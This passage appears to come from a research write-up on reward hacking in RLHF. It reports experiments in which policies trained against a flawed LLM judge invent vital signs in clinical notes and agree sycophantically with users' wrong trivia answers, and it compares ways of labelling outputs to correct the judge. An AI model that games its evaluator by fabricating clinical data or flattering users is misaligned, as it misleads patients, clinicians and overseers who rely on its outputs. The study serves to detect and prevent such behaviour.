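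GPT-5.6 Terra, in place of physicians, labelled just eight notes in each version of the experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. The policy then trained against the revised judge with DPO for up to 128 updates. The table gives the final results on 16 new transcripts, pooled over three runs (192 notes for each trained policy and 64 for the untrained one).

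| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness according to the original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Starting policy | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Envelope | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The two trained policies differed in quality by 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150), and the original judge scored the worse one higher. The policy trained with the envelope labels had a final quality of 0.658, well within sampling error of the untrained policy's 0.651, so the labels mainly prevented training from lowering quality.

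The harm took time to appear. Both trained policies invented vital signs in 0.5% of notes after 32 updates, and in 15.1% and 2.1% after 64. The harm also varied between runs, with one of the three producing 26 of the 38 notes behind the 19.8% figure. As a further baseline, the researchers trained one policy against the original judge. After 64 updates, 15 of its 64 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 13 with starting-policy labels and none with envelope labels in the same run.

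The editor did learn from the starting policy's eight notes, since all six sets of revised instructions required the judge to check notes against the transcript. Instructions based on envelope notes assigned the lowest score to any note with an invented number in the vital signs, while those based on the starting policy's notes only capped or reduced the score.

An earlier version of the experiment used Qwen2.5 models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both reference and editor. In a single run with 1,600 notes per policy, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs was 0.8% for the untrained policy, 22.1% after training against the original judge, 17.4% with labels on outputs from the starting policy, and 0.2% with labels on outputs from the envelope.

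In both versions, the model that supplied the labels also graded the results, so the quality scores would not reveal its consistent errors. The counts of invented numbers are more trustworthy, since anyone can check them against a transcript. The training was also far from the exact tilt, because each policy learned from only 32 comparisons between notes that the starting policy had written. The experiment therefore supports the choice of labels but does not test the theorem.

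### Sycophantic answers

The second experiment matches the theory more closely. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and it had a short factual text that supported the correct one. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the exact tilt at $\beta = 0.25$ for 58 questions, without training a model, and corrected the judge only on labelled answers.

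The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting on the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%.

| Source of the labelled answers | Error after 256 labels | Average number of labels to cover all 116 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | More than 14,000 |
| Judge-trained policy | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

About 97% of the labels from the starting policy went to correct answers, compared with half of those from the envelope. The starting policy's 256 labels still included about eight wrong answers on average, and a calibration curve fitted to the judge's score could probably have used those eight to correct the judge on every question. Correcting each answer separately makes the difference between the labelling methods larger than it would be with a method that generalises.

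### When the judge-trained policy is enough

The envelope requires an extra step after training against the uncorrected judge, and that step brought no benefit on the clinical notes. After 64 updates, 29 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs when the labeled outputs came from the starting policy, compared with 4 when they came from the envelope and 1 when they came directly from the judge-trained policy. Labeling the judge-trained policy's outputs also led to 1.06 fewer unsupported claims per note than using the envelope (95% interval 0.28 to 2.03).

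The acceptance formula suggests why. When the reward and the judge's score both lie between 0 and 1, their difference has a range of at most 2, so $S = 2$ is enough. The clinical experiment set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the envelope, which makes $e^{S/\beta}$ about 500 million. A note of several hundred tokens typically has a probability many orders of magnitude below one in 500 million, so the developer would accept practically every note, and the envelope would be almost identical to the judge-trained policy. To make the two differ, the researchers chose $S$ separately for each transcript, from 2 to 256, to accept about 80% of notes. For long texts, this mostly discards the most probable fifth, which tends to include short and predictable notes.

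The extra step matters more when the judge overrates several outputs by different amounts. In a simulation, the judge gave four equally bad outputs scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the judge-trained policy produces the first about 400 times as often as the second, so labeling samples from it corrects one error and misses the rest. With 64 labels, this approach left the loss above 3.4, while envelope sampling reduced it below 0.2. The loss without correction was about 4.0. The envelope also helps when the judge underrates good, common outputs, because the judge-trained policy stops producing them.

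Rejection sampling takes a lot of computation in exactly these cases. Even with five possible outputs, the simulation would have needed about 13 million draws per accepted sample. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that a developer can instead train on the judge's score plus a bonus of $\beta \log w(\pi_j(y))$, because the exact tilt of this combined reward is the envelope. They tested this only on problems small enough to list every output.

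### Relabelling between rounds

Another way to find several errors is to correct the most attractive one, train again and label the new policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator to label pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the reward model with PPO.

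In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement did not depend on a larger training set. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked even better. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

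Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting each round from the initial policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged training had reduced the variety of its responses, which limited how much a better reward model could improve it. Restarting avoids this but discards earlier training. The envelope protocol also discards a policy, the one trained against the uncorrected judge, but collects labels only once.

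### Updating the evaluator during training

The rounds can be as short as a single batch. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter Gemma policy after every 64 new comparisons. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. The method modelled uncertainty about the reward and used it to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000 labels of the starting policy's responses.

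Performance eventually collapsed in earlier versions of the method despite frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal of every response. The tenfold saving therefore reflects the whole method, not only its choice of which outputs to label. The simulator that produced the labels also scored the final policies, so the experiment does not show how errors in the labels would affect the method.

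An evaluator can also change during training without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and retrains a small part of it at every step. The retraining treats the reward model's highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and its lowest-scoring response as rejected. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the final scoring layer, without the activations, reached 31.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

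The activations evidently carry useful information, but this method has no outside check on the evaluator. If the reward model overrates a bad response enough to rank it first, the update treats that response as preferred and strengthens the error. To guard against this, *AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble of reward models. When they disagree on a comparison, it gets a label from a trusted source and uses it to update both the policy and the ensemble. When they agree, it uses their label to update only the policy.

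### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, leave the reward model fixed and use a stronger judge for difficult comparisons. Their reward model compares two responses at a time and measures its uncertainty by how far the pair lies from its 6,766 training comparisons. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which response is better. A response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other responses in its group.

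The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to mislead reward models with differences in style. The reward model alone scored 68.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 88.1%.

| Share of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain comparisons | Random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The benefit after training was smaller. An eight-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending the most uncertain 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised the win rate to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%.

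Routing misses confident errors, as an ensemble penalty does. For example, the judge might score a note with an invented blood pressure as confidently as one with a real reading. Labeling the judge-trained policy's outputs could still catch the error, because training against the judge makes such notes common whether or not the judge is uncertain about them.
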